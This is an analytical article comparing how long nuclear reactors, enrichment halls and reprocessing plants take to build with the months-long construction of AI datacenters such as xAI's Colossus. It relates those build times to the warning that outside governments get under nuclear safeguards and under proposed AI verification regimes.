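# Construction Speed and Detection Windows: AI Datacenters Compared with Nuclear Facilities

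## What a detection window is

A detection window is the time between the first sign of a project that an outsider could observe and the result that the outsider wants to prevent. Nuclear facilities usually take years to build, which gives other governments time to notice a site, work out what it is for and act. Some AI datacenters have gone up in months. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it brought its Colossus cluster in Memphis online within 122 days of starting work.

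Construction is only one part of the detection window, so building faster doesn't necessarily leave outsiders far less time. An owner may order parts or file papers long before construction starts, and a finished plant may have to run for months or years before it produces anything of concern.

### What the facilities make

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms, which releases heat that a power station turns into electricity. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature and can form the core of a bomb. The used fuel contains this plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A bomb-maker can't use the plutonium until a reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel and chemically separated it out. Reprocessing also has a peaceful use, since some reactors can burn the recovered plutonium as fuel.

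An enrichment hall provides a second route to a bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share step by step. Most power reactors need a few percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts uranium as highly enriched from 20% upward, and bomb designers generally want about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for either use, so the building alone is not enough to establish what its owner intends.

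The chips in an AI datacenter train AI models, which takes an enormous amount of calculation on a body of data, and then run copies of the models for users. A model is a file, so the datacenter produces no material that could be weighed. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on how states might check one another's claims about AI, identifies computing hardware as one of the most promising things to watch, because chips are physical and large collections of them are detectable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

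Early knowledge matters for much the same reason in all four cases. A government can inspect a building, bargain over it, cut off its supplies or, at the extreme, bomb it. It can do far less about eight kilograms of plutonium in an unknown location, or about a model that its owner has already copied to machines elsewhere.

### The formula and an invented example

The intervals fit into one sum:

spare time = pre-construction lead + build time + use time − (noticing + interpreting + responding)

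The first three terms make up the detection window. Pre-construction lead is the warning that orders, permits or declarations give before work on the site is visible. Build time runs from the first visible work to first operation. Use time runs from first operation to the feared result, such as enough material for one bomb or a finished AI model.

The terms in brackets measure the time observers take. Noticing lasts from the first observable sign until someone spots it, interpreting from then until the observers establish what the building is for, and responding from that finding until some action takes effect. A positive result is the time the observers have to spare, and a negative result is how late they are.

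In a hypothetical case, a country gives no advance warning, spends 60 months building a plant and then runs it for 12 months before it has what it wants, so the detection window is 72 months. Its neighbours take 18 months to notice the site, 6 to establish its purpose and 12 to act. They need 36 months in total, which leaves 36 to spare. If the country instead builds the plant in 4 months and nothing else changes, the window shrinks to 16 months and the neighbours are 20 months too late.

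The break-even build time in this case is 24 months. Faster building only reduces the neighbours' slack until it reaches that point, after which each month the builder saves makes them a month later. In the 4-month case, better surveillance would not fully solve the problem, because even if the neighbours noticed the site on the first day, they would still need 18 months and the window would be only 16. With 20 months of pre-construction lead, they would finish exactly on time.

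All of this assumes that the observers' times stay fixed while the builder speeds up, which is doubtful, at least for noticing. Suppose the neighbours spot the site when the work reaches some recognisable stage, such as the arrival of cooling equipment, which a faster builder reaches sooner. In the slow case they noticed after 18 of 60 months, 30% of the way through. At the same point in a 4-month project they would notice after 1.2 months, need 19.2 months altogether, and be about 3 months late instead of 20. The times for interpreting and responding are less likely to shrink, because faster construction doesn't shorten a diplomatic conference.

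The example also assumes that it is too late to intervene once the window ends, because the facility has already made its product. That assumption is too strong for a plant that has made material for one bomb, since shutting it down before it makes enough for ten would still help a great deal. It may be closer to the truth for an AI model, although the model still needs chips to run, and a government might still be able to keep them from its owner.

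The sum also makes a smaller simplification by assuming that each interval starts when the previous one ends. In practice, intervals can overlap. A datacenter can start running its first hall while builders are working on the next, and a government can prepare sanctions before its analysts are certain. Months that fall in more than one interval should be counted only once.

### "Timely warning" and the debate of the 1970s

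American nuclear policy has used arithmetic of this kind for about half a century. It arose from the question of whether the United States should let its customers reprocess reactor fuel it had sold them. Before 1978, American practice was haphazard and officials granted reprocessing requests almost automatically, according to Greenberg (2019) in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*. President Carter wanted a sharp change, so he banned the reprocessing of spent fuel in the United States and supported a new export law, as *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* recounts.

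That law, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, required the Secretary of Energy to judge whether approving reprocessing abroad would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The Secretary had to give "foremost consideration" to timely warning, which meant that the United States would learn of any diversion (the removal of material from its permitted peaceful use) well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

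The clearest version of the arithmetic appears in GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion from the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress. It came from Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member, who distinguished four intervals. Detection time is the time from diversion to discovery. Conversion time is what the country needs to make the diverted material into an explosive device. Warning time is what remains of conversion time after detection. Reaction time is what the United States needs to put together an effective diplomatic response. In symbols:

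warning time = conversion time − detection time

The warning is timely if warning time is longer than reaction time. Subtracting reaction time from warning time gives the spare-time formula with a shorter window. Conversion time replaces the lead, building and use times, while detection time covers noticing and interpreting, and reaction time responding.

The parties to the dispute agreed that conversion time was a technical matter and that reaction time was partly political, but they disagreed about detection time. In 1977 a House committee had wanted officials to assume that the country had already done its weapons research and design and lacked only the material. The committee also assumed that the United States would learn of a diversion only when the monitoring system detected it. Under these assumptions, ordinary reprocessing failed the test because the committee expected at most a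 few days or weeks of warning.

The executive branch objected that such a strict rule could forbid every form of reprocessing and spoil its negotiations with other countries. Congress softened the text and allowed officials to weigh other factors alongside timely warning. Officials later argued that with some countries, American intelligence would learn of a diversion before it happened. GAO accepted this as a lawful reading of the act but held that political judgments could not replace a technical estimate of how fast the country could make a bomb. It found no such estimate in the reports to Congress on two plutonium transfers, to Switzerland and Japan.

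Greenberg is much harsher about what followed. In the agreement with Japan that the Reagan administration sent to Congress in 1987, the United States consented decades in advance to reprocessing, some of it in plants that did not yet exist. The administration based its finding of timely warning on a broad mix of industrial, scientific and political indicators. Greenberg objects that nobody can judge today how much warning they will have in thirty years. The same objection applies to any estimate of spare time, because each term in it can change while a rule based on the old values stays in force.

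### The IAEA's quantities and times

The IAEA's standard is weaker than the 1978 act's. Greenberg points out that the IAEA promises timely detection, which means finding a diversion within the time it would take to convert the material. The act called for warning well before that time ran out.

To plan its inspections, the IAEA needs to know how much nuclear material matters and how quickly a country could use it. The 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The glossary defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given form of material into the finished metal parts of a bomb, excluding the time to transport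 the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

The timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect an abrupt diversion. The IAEA listed them in the 2001 edition of its glossary for states where it had not concluded that all nuclear material and activities were declared. It may apply longer goals in states where it has reached that conclusion.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
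|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In every row, the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. If inspectors found diverted metal only at the end of the one-month goal, a country that needed 7 to 10 days would have finished its metal parts about three weeks earlier. By Weiss's test, such a warning has no value, even before subtracting reaction time. The goals make more sense as a deterrent, because they are outer limits and a government considering cheating has to account for the risk that inspectors will find the loss sooner.

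These figures all exclude the time it takes to construct a building. Conversion time is counted from when material goes missing, on the assumption that every necessary plant already exists, the country has tested its processes on dummy material, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready.

The 1977 House committee came closest to counting construction as part of the warning. Its benchmark was the warning the United States would have if used fuel were in verified storage in a country with no reprocessing plant. That country would have to build a plant, or get access to one, before it could extract the plutonium, so much of the warning would come from construction.

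Breakout time, the central measure in the debate over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, also leaves out construction. It is the time from a country's decision to abandon its restrictions until it has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, using centrifuges it has already installed. The Obama administration put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal, and said that limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks would extend it to at least a year. Breakout time resembles use time, but it counts from a decision rather than from first operation, and it does not cover undiscovered secret plants.

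### How AI governance took up the comparison

In an older line of thought, construction itself is the warning sign. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed to the US State Department that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. It rejected reliance on inspection alone, concluding that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion as long as nations ran their own reactors.

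If only the authority were allowed to build reactors, however, anyone else who started building one would be breaking the rule, whatever its stated purpose. Other countries could act at once, without waiting for proof of misuse. In the formula's terms, the rule cuts the time spent on interpretation to almost nothing and moves the alarm forward to the construction stage.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also expected the builders to be slow, arguing that even a country with all the theoretical knowledge would need a major programme "surely lasting many years" to produce atomic weapons. Governments never adopted its plan.

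Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, refer to that document when they call for "early and reliable warning signs" that a country has broken an AI agreement. They consider two kinds of breach, an unauthorized datacenter and an unauthorized training run, and describe ten ways to detect them. Some methods, such as checking satellite and infrared images, power consumption and customs records, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others depend on inspections or changes to the chips. They use "early" to mean before the country has gained any meaningful advantage from the breach. This is the same type of deadline as the 1978 act's, though it doesn't specify a number of months.

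A year earlier, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) had examined the nuclear record to see whether states could police an AI treaty. Baker concluded that they could with enough preparation, above all the development of secure and affordable ways to check AI chips. The foreseeable difficulties would then be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Baker also argued that states must be able to catch cheating quickly, or it becomes more likely.

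According to Baker's history, the IAEA's early inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Yet in every known case, Baker reports, either somebody discovered the weapons programme or the country abandoned it before it had a weapon. This record is consistent with the idea that nuclear programmes took long enough for even slow observers to find them, but it doesn't prove it, because some countries gave up for reasons of their own. An AI project that takes months would give the same kind of inspection system much less time.

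The comparison is weakest at the end of the window. For a nuclear plant, the significant quantity sets a fixed end point, and the 8 kg figure for plutonium is the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries. The nearest counterpart for AI is a threshold for the computation used in a training run, which Wasil and colleagues express in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. They put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that the computing resources for training frontier AI have doubled about every six months over the past decade. At that rate, a threshold equal to one year's largest training run would be a quarter of the largest run a year later, so any figure for an AI project's use time needs a date as well as a threshold.

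## How long reactors, enrichment halls and reprocessing plants take to build

The idea that nuclear facilities take years to build comes mostly from power reactors, which have by far the best public statistics. Enrichment halls and reprocessing plants matter more for weapons proliferation, but few exist and some owners kept theirs secret, so the evidence on their construction times comes from individual cases.

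### Power reactors

The usual reference is the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, a yearly survey by an international team. Its 2026 edition came out on 29 September (nuclear-news, *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out*, 2026). The sixteen reactors that joined an electricity grid between 2023 and 2025 took an average of 10.9 years to build, and none met its original schedule, according to an article on the survey by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія*.

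With only sixteen reactors, one outlier can change the average a lot. Mochovce-3 in Slovakia joined the grid in January 2023, more than 35 years after construction began. The money had run out in the early 1990s, and work did not resume until the late 2000s. The other fifteen reactors took about nine years on average.

Construction times vary widely, even among completed reactors. The seven that started up in 2024 took an average of 9.6 years from the start of construction to grid connection, according to WISE (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power. They ranged from about five years for Zhangzhou-1 in China (October 2019 to November 2024) to 17 years for Flamanville-3 in France.

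China builds reactors faster than any other country. Its reactors took an average of six years to build between 2012 and 2021, against a world average of about nine, according to US Energy Information Administration figures reprinted in energysecurityfreedom's *Why Trump's Push Is Critical*. The agency puts more recent Chinese projects, at home and abroad, at five to seven years. China orders standard designs in batches of six to ten and makes most of the main components itself. A large, experienced industry with strong reasons to hurry can therefore build a reactor in roughly five years, and a country building its first power reactor would probably take longer.

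Nuclear plants were already slow to build in the 1970s. American plants averaged 102 months (eight and a half years) of construction in 1978, according to GAO's *Nuclear Construction Times for the Second and Subsequent Plants* (1979), though GAO thought the official statistics overstated the time for the second and later plants at a shared site. GAO's *Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes* (1977) reported that a utility needed ten years or more to plan, license and complete a plant.

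All these averages understate the detection window, because by convention construction of a reactor starts when the builders pour the first concrete for its foundation. Before that they clear the land, dig a large hole and put up workshops, all of which is visible from above. At Vogtle-3 in the US state of Georgia, the owner got permission for early site work in August 2009, poured the first reactor concrete in March 2013 and connected the plant to the grid in the spring of 2023. The official construction time is ten years, but visible work went on for more than thirteen. The choice of starting date probably also explains why Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* gives Flamanville-3 18 years rather than 17, since site work there began in 2006 and the builders poured the first concrete in December 2007.

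A five-year schedule divides very roughly into two years of concrete and steelwork, two years of installing pipes, cables and machinery, and a year of testing. Most of the steps have to happen in order. Workers can't install the reactor vessel until the surrounding structure can support it, and operators can't load fuel until they have tested the cooling system under pressure. Inspectors check welds and concrete along the way, and a failed check can mean tearing out finished work. Extra money and labour shorten some of these steps, but the reactor produces nothing until it is complete.

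### Reactors built only for plutonium

Much of the work of building a nuclear power station has nothing to do with making plutonium. The station needs turbines, a grid connection, a regulator's approval, a reactor that can run hot and under high pressure for decades, and a containment building strong enough to hold in radioactive material after an accident. A government that wants only plutonium can do without the turbines and grid connection, accept a much shorter working life and, if it is reckless enough, skip most of the safety measures.

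The United States saved a lot of time this way when it built its wartime plutonium reactors. The chemical company DuPont began work on the building for Hanford's B Reactor, the first full-scale plutonium reactor, in October 1943. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction just under a year later, on 26 September 1944. Its smaller predecessor, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had taken nine months, from February to November 1943. Two more reactors of B's design were running at Hanford by the end of February 1945.

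"About a year" is therefore correct for the reactor itself but less accurate for the site, because DuPont broke ground at Hanford in March 1943 and spent months on roads, housing and other preparations. An enemy with aerial photography could have seen work at the site about 18 months before the first chain reaction.

Few governments could recreate the conditions under which the United States built the B Reactor. The Manhattan Project had priority for American materials and labour, and Hanford's construction workforce peaked at about 45,000. The B Reactor shows that physics and engineering don't require five years, but building it that quickly took a project so large that it would be very hard to hide today.

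Other countries took longer on similar projects. Britain started work at Windscale in September 1947 and had its first plutonium reactor running three years later, in October 1950. North Korea began building its small reactor at Yongbyon around 1980 and first ran it in August 1986. Syria had spent about six years on a reactor at Al Kibar, and had not yet run it, when Israel bombed it in 2007. Three to seven years is a better estimate than Hanford's construction time for a country with limited industry that is building in secret.

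### Enrichment halls

A centrifuge plant can start enriching uranium long before it reaches full capacity. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a group called a cascade. A large plant has many cascades, and the owner can start the first while installers are still working on the others.

Urenco's commercial enrichment plant at Eunice, New Mexico, took just under four years from the start of construction in August 2006 to first enrichment in June 2010. The company had applied for a licence in December 2003 and received it in June 2006, so the application gave the public two years and eight months of warning before construction began. Urenco kept adding cascades for years after 2010.

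North Korea was much quicker. On 12 November 2010, officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed three visitors from Stanford University an enrichment plant in a building where none of them had expected one. One visitor, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described a modern, small industrial-scale facility with 2,000 centrifuges in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010). His hosts told him that they had started installing it in April 2009 and had only recently finished, and that it was already producing low-enriched uranium.

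That makes at most 19 months from start to operation. The hosts had an obvious motive to exaggerate their speed, but the start date has some outside support. *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010), a post on Arms Control Wonk, places the hall in the previously empty Fuel Fabrication Plant and includes a photograph of a machine shop there without its lathes. International inspectors had been monitoring that plant under an agreement to disable it until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. North Korea could hardly have filled the building with centrifuges while they were there. The end date is weaker, because Hecker saw the machines but could not confirm that they were enriching uranium.

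Outsiders knew that North Korea had a uranium-enrichment programme but not how far the work had gone. North Korea first admitted to the programme in June 2009 and announced in September that it had completed the "experimental phase", according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. Hecker had expected to see a couple of dozen centrifuges and called the sight of "hundreds and hundreds" stunning. He wrote in an article the following month that the admission had not surprised him but the size and sophistication of the hall had.

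Satellites photographed the North Korean complex throughout construction. Their images showed the excavation for a new reactor nearby and a new bright blue roof on the old fuel plant. They could not show the centrifuges under that roof, and an ageing industrial building can get a new roof for many innocent reasons. *Hinge Points*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the centrifuge plant as "built unnoticed by the world", even though the complex was one of the most closely watched places on earth. Outsiders learned of the plant only when North Korea invited them to see it.

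Using an existing building saved the time needed for digging, foundations and walls, which are also the stages easiest to see by satellite. Iran's halls at Natanz and Fordow, by contrast, required excavation on a scale that was hard to disguise. When North Korea enlarged the Yongbyon hall in 2013, satellite images showed the roof doubling in area within a few months, but by then analysts knew what the building was for.

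Hecker's hosts showed him that new reactor on the same day. It was an experimental power reactor of 25 to 30 megawatts, and its builders had only recently started. They hoped to run it in 2012, a target Hecker thought much too optimistic. The IAEA did not see signs of commissioning until October 2023, when warm water began to flow steadily from the reactor's cooling system. The same government, at the same complex and under many of the same sanctions, needed at most 19 months for the enrichment hall and about 13 years for the reactor. North Korea had never built a reactor of that type before and may have given the project a lower priority, but the gap is much too large for a difference in effort to explain.

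### Reprocessing plants

Build times for reprocessing plants range from decades to a few months, although the shortest figure exists only on paper.

Japan Nuclear Fuel began building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and planned to finish it in 1997, according to Reuters' *Japan Nuclear Fuel says reprocessing plant completion delayed due to screening process*. The company has postponed completion 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, almost 34 years after construction began. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that the governor of Aomori, the plant's prefecture, has said completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government maintains that the deadline is unchanged.

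The governor has reason for doubt, because in June 2026 the company had only just finished its first complete explanation of the design to the regulator. It expected to take another three or four months to prepare the amended application, according to *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), a progress report on the website of Japan's economy ministry (METI). That leaves about half a year for the regulator to approve the application and for the company to complete the remaining inspections.

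Very little of the recent delay has come from construction. By July 2024 the builders had finished about 99% of the main works and the operators about 96% of the tests with radioactive material, according to Aomori Prefecture. Earlier, problems with the furnace that seals radioactive waste in glass had delayed the company for years, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 it had to meet much stricter safety rules. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) lists a review of how the ground under the plant would behave in an earthquake as a main cause of the 27th delay. It also reports the regulator's worry that the schedule was driving the project. A government rushing to make a bomb would not wait for that kind of earthquake review.

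The figure of 34 years is also too long for a detection window, which should end when a plant first separates plutonium, even in tests. By that measure, Rokkasho took 13 years to build. In March 2006 the operators began feeding used fuel through the plant as part of their tests, and by 2008 they had separated more than three tonnes of plutonium, or several hundred significant quantities of 8 kg each. Japan made the material openly and under inspection, so nobody treated it as a warning sign.

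Commercial operation will come later. The company plans to extract 0.6 tonnes of plutonium from 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The company doesn't expect to process 400 tonnes of fuel a year until fiscal 2030.

At the other extreme, a memo by staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, dated 30 August 1977, outlined a simple plant for reprocessing used fuel from power reactors. They estimated that it could begin operating four to six months after construction started. The memo came during the American debate over nuclear exports. The House committee's benchmark counted the time needed to build a reprocessing plant as warning time, and a plant built in a few months would remove most of that warning.

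GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) examined whether countries with commercial nuclear power stations but no nuclear weapons could build and run a reprocessing plant, and whether they could do so quickly and secretly. GAO accepted that many of them could do it without time constraints, but had doubts about the speed and secrecy. Secrecy is partly a matter for intelligence agencies, and GAO sent its draft to the CIA for comment about five weeks before publication, according to the CIA's *GAO DRAFT REPORT ENTITLED(SANITIZED)* (1978).

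GAO was right to separate the three questions, because the answers involve trade-offs. A country can build faster by hiring more people, ordering everything at once and working around the clock, but each of these gives outsiders more to notice. It can also spend years quietly training staff and collecting equipment, then assemble the plant quickly. The estimate of four to six months would then be accurate only for the last part of a much longer project.

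No country is known to have built a working plant on the Oak Ridge schedule, and the nearest historical cases took longer. DuPont built Hanford's T Plant, which separated the site's first plutonium, in at most 18 months, from early groundwork in June 1943 to the first batch of fuel in December 1944. India started building its first reprocessing plant, at Trombay near Mumbai, in 1961 and was operating it in 1964, with an American firm's help on the design. T Plant was far larger than the plant in the memo, so it doesn't refute the estimate, but its builders had wartime priority and still took up to three times as long as the memo's upper figure. The estimate of four to six months is best read as what experienced specialists thought people like themselves could do. A year or two seems more sensible for a capable country that has prepared in advance.

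### Learning the technology

The Yongbyon hall took 19 months only because North Korea already knew how to make centrifuges. Around 2000, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network had supplied it with about two dozen machines to copy, and in 2002 American officials accused the country of running an enrichment programme. To make all 2,000 centrifuges during the 19 months, North Korea would have had to produce more than 100 a month from the start. It is much more likely that it had spent years developing and making them elsewhere. The whole effort probably lasted a decade or more, and outsiders never saw most of it.

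Iran spent even longer on the learning stage. It told the IAEA that it started centrifuge work in 1985, and it announced its first enrichment to reactor grade in April 2006, 21 years later. Construction took only the last few of those years.

The years spent learning may leave no visible site, because a team testing a few machines needs only a workshop and some electricity. Those years add to the detection window only if somebody notices the purchases, recruits an informer or intercepts a message. Outsiders can therefore see less than two years of construction in a programme that takes ten or twenty.

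R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, has argued that even the learning stage is no longer much of an obstacle. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) writes that the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s technology, is now within reach of nearly all states without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Fourteen of them developed working machines "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now muster those resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

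Kemp's explanation is that centrifuge technology has not advanced, while the industrial skills of ordinary countries have improved. Access to technology held countries back at first, but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. He also argues that a small centrifuge plant is hard to detect because it fits into an ordinary building, draws little power and releases very little that instruments could pick up from a distance. If a country can develop the machines itself and house them unobtrusively, neither export controls nor satellites will reliably stop it. Kemp concludes that governments may have to return to institutions that work on motives, so that countries don't want nuclear weapons.

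The strongest evidence on the other side is the record of past programmes. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that weapons projects have become slower, even though the knowledge has become easier to get. Projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average to produce a bomb. Most later projects failed, and those that succeeded took about seventeen years. Hymans blamed political leaders who bullied their scientists, hired for loyalty and kept changing the goals. Libya fits his account well, since it bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network but still had no working plant when it gave up its programme at the end of 2003.

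The two arguments can mostly be reconciled, because Kemp describes what a competent small team can do, and Hymans describes what happens to such teams under many of the governments that want a bomb. Kemp's count of fourteen countries is also about acquiring centrifuges, not finishing a bomb, and getting one centrifuge to work is much easier than running a thousand together for months. Hymans' averages are a reasonable guide to how soon the next typical programme will succeed. But a government planning its defences also has to consider a well-run programme, and nobody has convincingly rebutted Kemp on that case. Yongbyon is a worrying precedent, because a poor and isolated country secretly achieved much of what he says is possible, although it had foreign help at the start.

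### Build times compared

The table gives build times alone and leaves out the years of learning. Some start dates are uncertain by several months.

| Facility | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 power reactors, 2023–2025 | Official start of construction | Grid connection | 10.9 years on average |
| Zhangzhou-1 power reactor, China | October 2019, first concrete | November 2024, grid connection | 5 years |
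| Experimental power reactor, Yongbyon | 2010, construction | October 2023, signs of commissioning | About 13 years |
| B Reactor, Hanford | October 1943, work on the reactor building | September 1944, first chain reaction | Just under 1 year |
| First plutonium reactor, Windscale | September 1947, site work | October 1950, operation | 3 years |
| Small plutonium reactor, Yongbyon | Around 1980, construction | August 1986, first chain reaction | About 6 years |
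| Urenco enrichment plant, New Mexico | August 2006, construction | June 2010, first enrichment | Just under 4 years |
| Enrichment hall, Yongbyon | April 2009, installation in an existing building | November 2010, operation according to the hosts | At most 19 months |
| T Plant, Hanford | June 1943, groundwork | December 1944, first fuel | At most 18 months |
| Reprocessing plant, Trombay | 1961, construction | 1964, operation | About 3 years |
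| Rokkasho reprocessing plant | 1993, construction | March 2006, first used fuel in tests | 13 years |
| Oak Ridge memo's reprocessing plant | Start of construction | First operation | 4–6 months, on paper only |

Every power reactor takes years to build, with about five as the practical minimum. Commercial enrichment and reprocessing plants also take years; their owners have to satisfy regulators and have little reason to rush. Plutonium reactors have taken years everywhere except in the United States in the 1940s.

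A country that has already mastered the centrifuge can quickly build an enrichment hall in an existing building. The Yongbyon installation took at most nineteen months, and a country with finished centrifuges in storage might well be faster. A small reprocessing plant might also be quick to build, though the evidence is a disputed estimate and one wartime project. These exceptions matter to anyone relying on slow construction for warning, because enrichment and reprocessing are the steps that turn uranium or used fuel into material for a bomb.

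## How AI datacenters are built in months

xAI installed its first cluster, now called Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, much as North Korea put its centrifuges into an existing building. On 2 September 2024, Elon Musk announced in a post that the cluster was online with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (2024). Musk didn't specify what he counted as the start, and the figure changes a good deal depending on which date is used.

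### Colossus 1, date by date

Electrolux stopped production in Memphis in June 2022 and announced on 22 December 2023 that it had sold the factory for $35 million (Electrolux Group, 2023). The buyer in December 2023 was an affiliate of Phoenix Investors, a company that buys old factories and rents them out, rather than xAI. Five days after the announcement, Phoenix Investors advertised the property as "ready for its next manufacturer" (*Building is immediately available for lease*, 2023).

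The buyer and seller both issued press releases about the purchase, and the landlord was advertising for a manufacturer at the end of December, so xAI's crews probably weren't in the building then. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter post about the site, says instead that there was no press release for the purchase and that xAI then built for six months before the public heard of the project.

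Musk's team began working with Memphis officials in early March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI to Develop New Supercomputer in Memphis* (2024). The first known work on the site dates from 24 April, when a new road appeared, according to *Colossus 1*, a timeline that the research institute Epoch AI compiled from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements.

The public announcement followed six weeks later, on 5 June. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) described the project as still "pending approval" by a local development agency and by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates the region's power. Outsiders expected a long wait, and a press report in late May had put completion at August 2025. The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) cited an unnamed source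 who said the cluster might be ready a year sooner, which proved correct.

Mobile gas generators reached the site in June, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. A vote on 9 July allowed the city's utility, MLGW, to raise the site's grid supply from 8 to 50 megawatts (MW) and committed it to 150 MW later, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*. On 22 July Musk announced that training had started. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the computing capacity of 25,000 H100 chips by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September. TVA's board approved the 150 MW supply on 7 November, two months after Musk declared the job finished.

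### July or September

Accounts differ on whether Colossus first operated in July or September 2024, but July is the better date for first training. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, says training began 19 days after the first rack (a cabinet of chips) arrived. If training began on 22 July, the first rack arrived on 3 July. A 2 September start would put that arrival on 14 August, but Epoch estimates that 25,000 chips' worth of equipment was already running on 11 August.

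September is a better date than July for the full cluster. xAI divided the 100,000 chips among four halls of 25,000, so it could train in one hall while crews fitted out the others. Musk mentioned 100,000 chips in his July post, but that many need about 139 MW for the computing equipment alone. The grid connection then supplied only 8 MW, and the vote to enlarge it had taken place less than two weeks earlier.

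Even the September claim is hard to confirm. If the grid was supplying 50 MW at the time, generators had to provide at least another 90 MW to run every chip at full load. Epoch's estimate for 2 September matches Musk's number, but Epoch relies partly on company statements, so the match isn't independent proof.

The table gives the elapsed time from each plausible start to each plausible end.

| Start | Date | To 22 July 2024, first training according to Musk | To 2 September 2024, 100,000 chips according to Musk |
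|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the factory announced | 22 December 2023 | 213 days | 255 days |
| Talks with Memphis officials | Early March 2024 | About 140 days | About 180 days |
| First visible work | 24 April 2024 | 89 days | 131 days |
| Start implied by Musk's 122 days | 3 May 2024 | 80 days | 122 days |
| Public announcement | 5 June 2024 | 47 days | 89 days |

Musk's figure is a fair measure of how long the work took. It starts nine days after the first visible roadworks, perhaps when xAI got into the building, and runs to the completion of the whole cluster. Counting from the sale of the factory roughly doubles it, to eight and a half months, but outsiders could not tell from the sale that the site would become a datacenter. The March talks and April roadworks contradict Hetzner's claim that xAI chose Memphis only in June, which would make the project even faster.

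Colossus 1 took roughly three to four months to build. The build time was 89 days if Musk's July announcement is accurate, or 109 days if measured to 11 August, the first date for which Epoch estimates any running capacity.

### What saved time

An observer can follow the construction of a datacenter on open land from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, install cooling and power equipment, and finally test everything. In Memphis, xAI moved into a factory dating from 2013, so the first several stages were already complete. The factory had 785,000 square feet of floor, ceilings up to 40 feet high, sprinklers, a cooling tower, heavy electrical feeds, wastewater treatment and 61 loading docks. Only the cooling and power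 needed major additions.

Getting power would normally have been the slow part. Cleanview reports that utilities told Musk's team it would take years, and that the wait for a large connection exceeds five years in some American markets. xAI instead rented gas generators delivered on trailers and ran the cluster on them, which later led to a dispute over permits.

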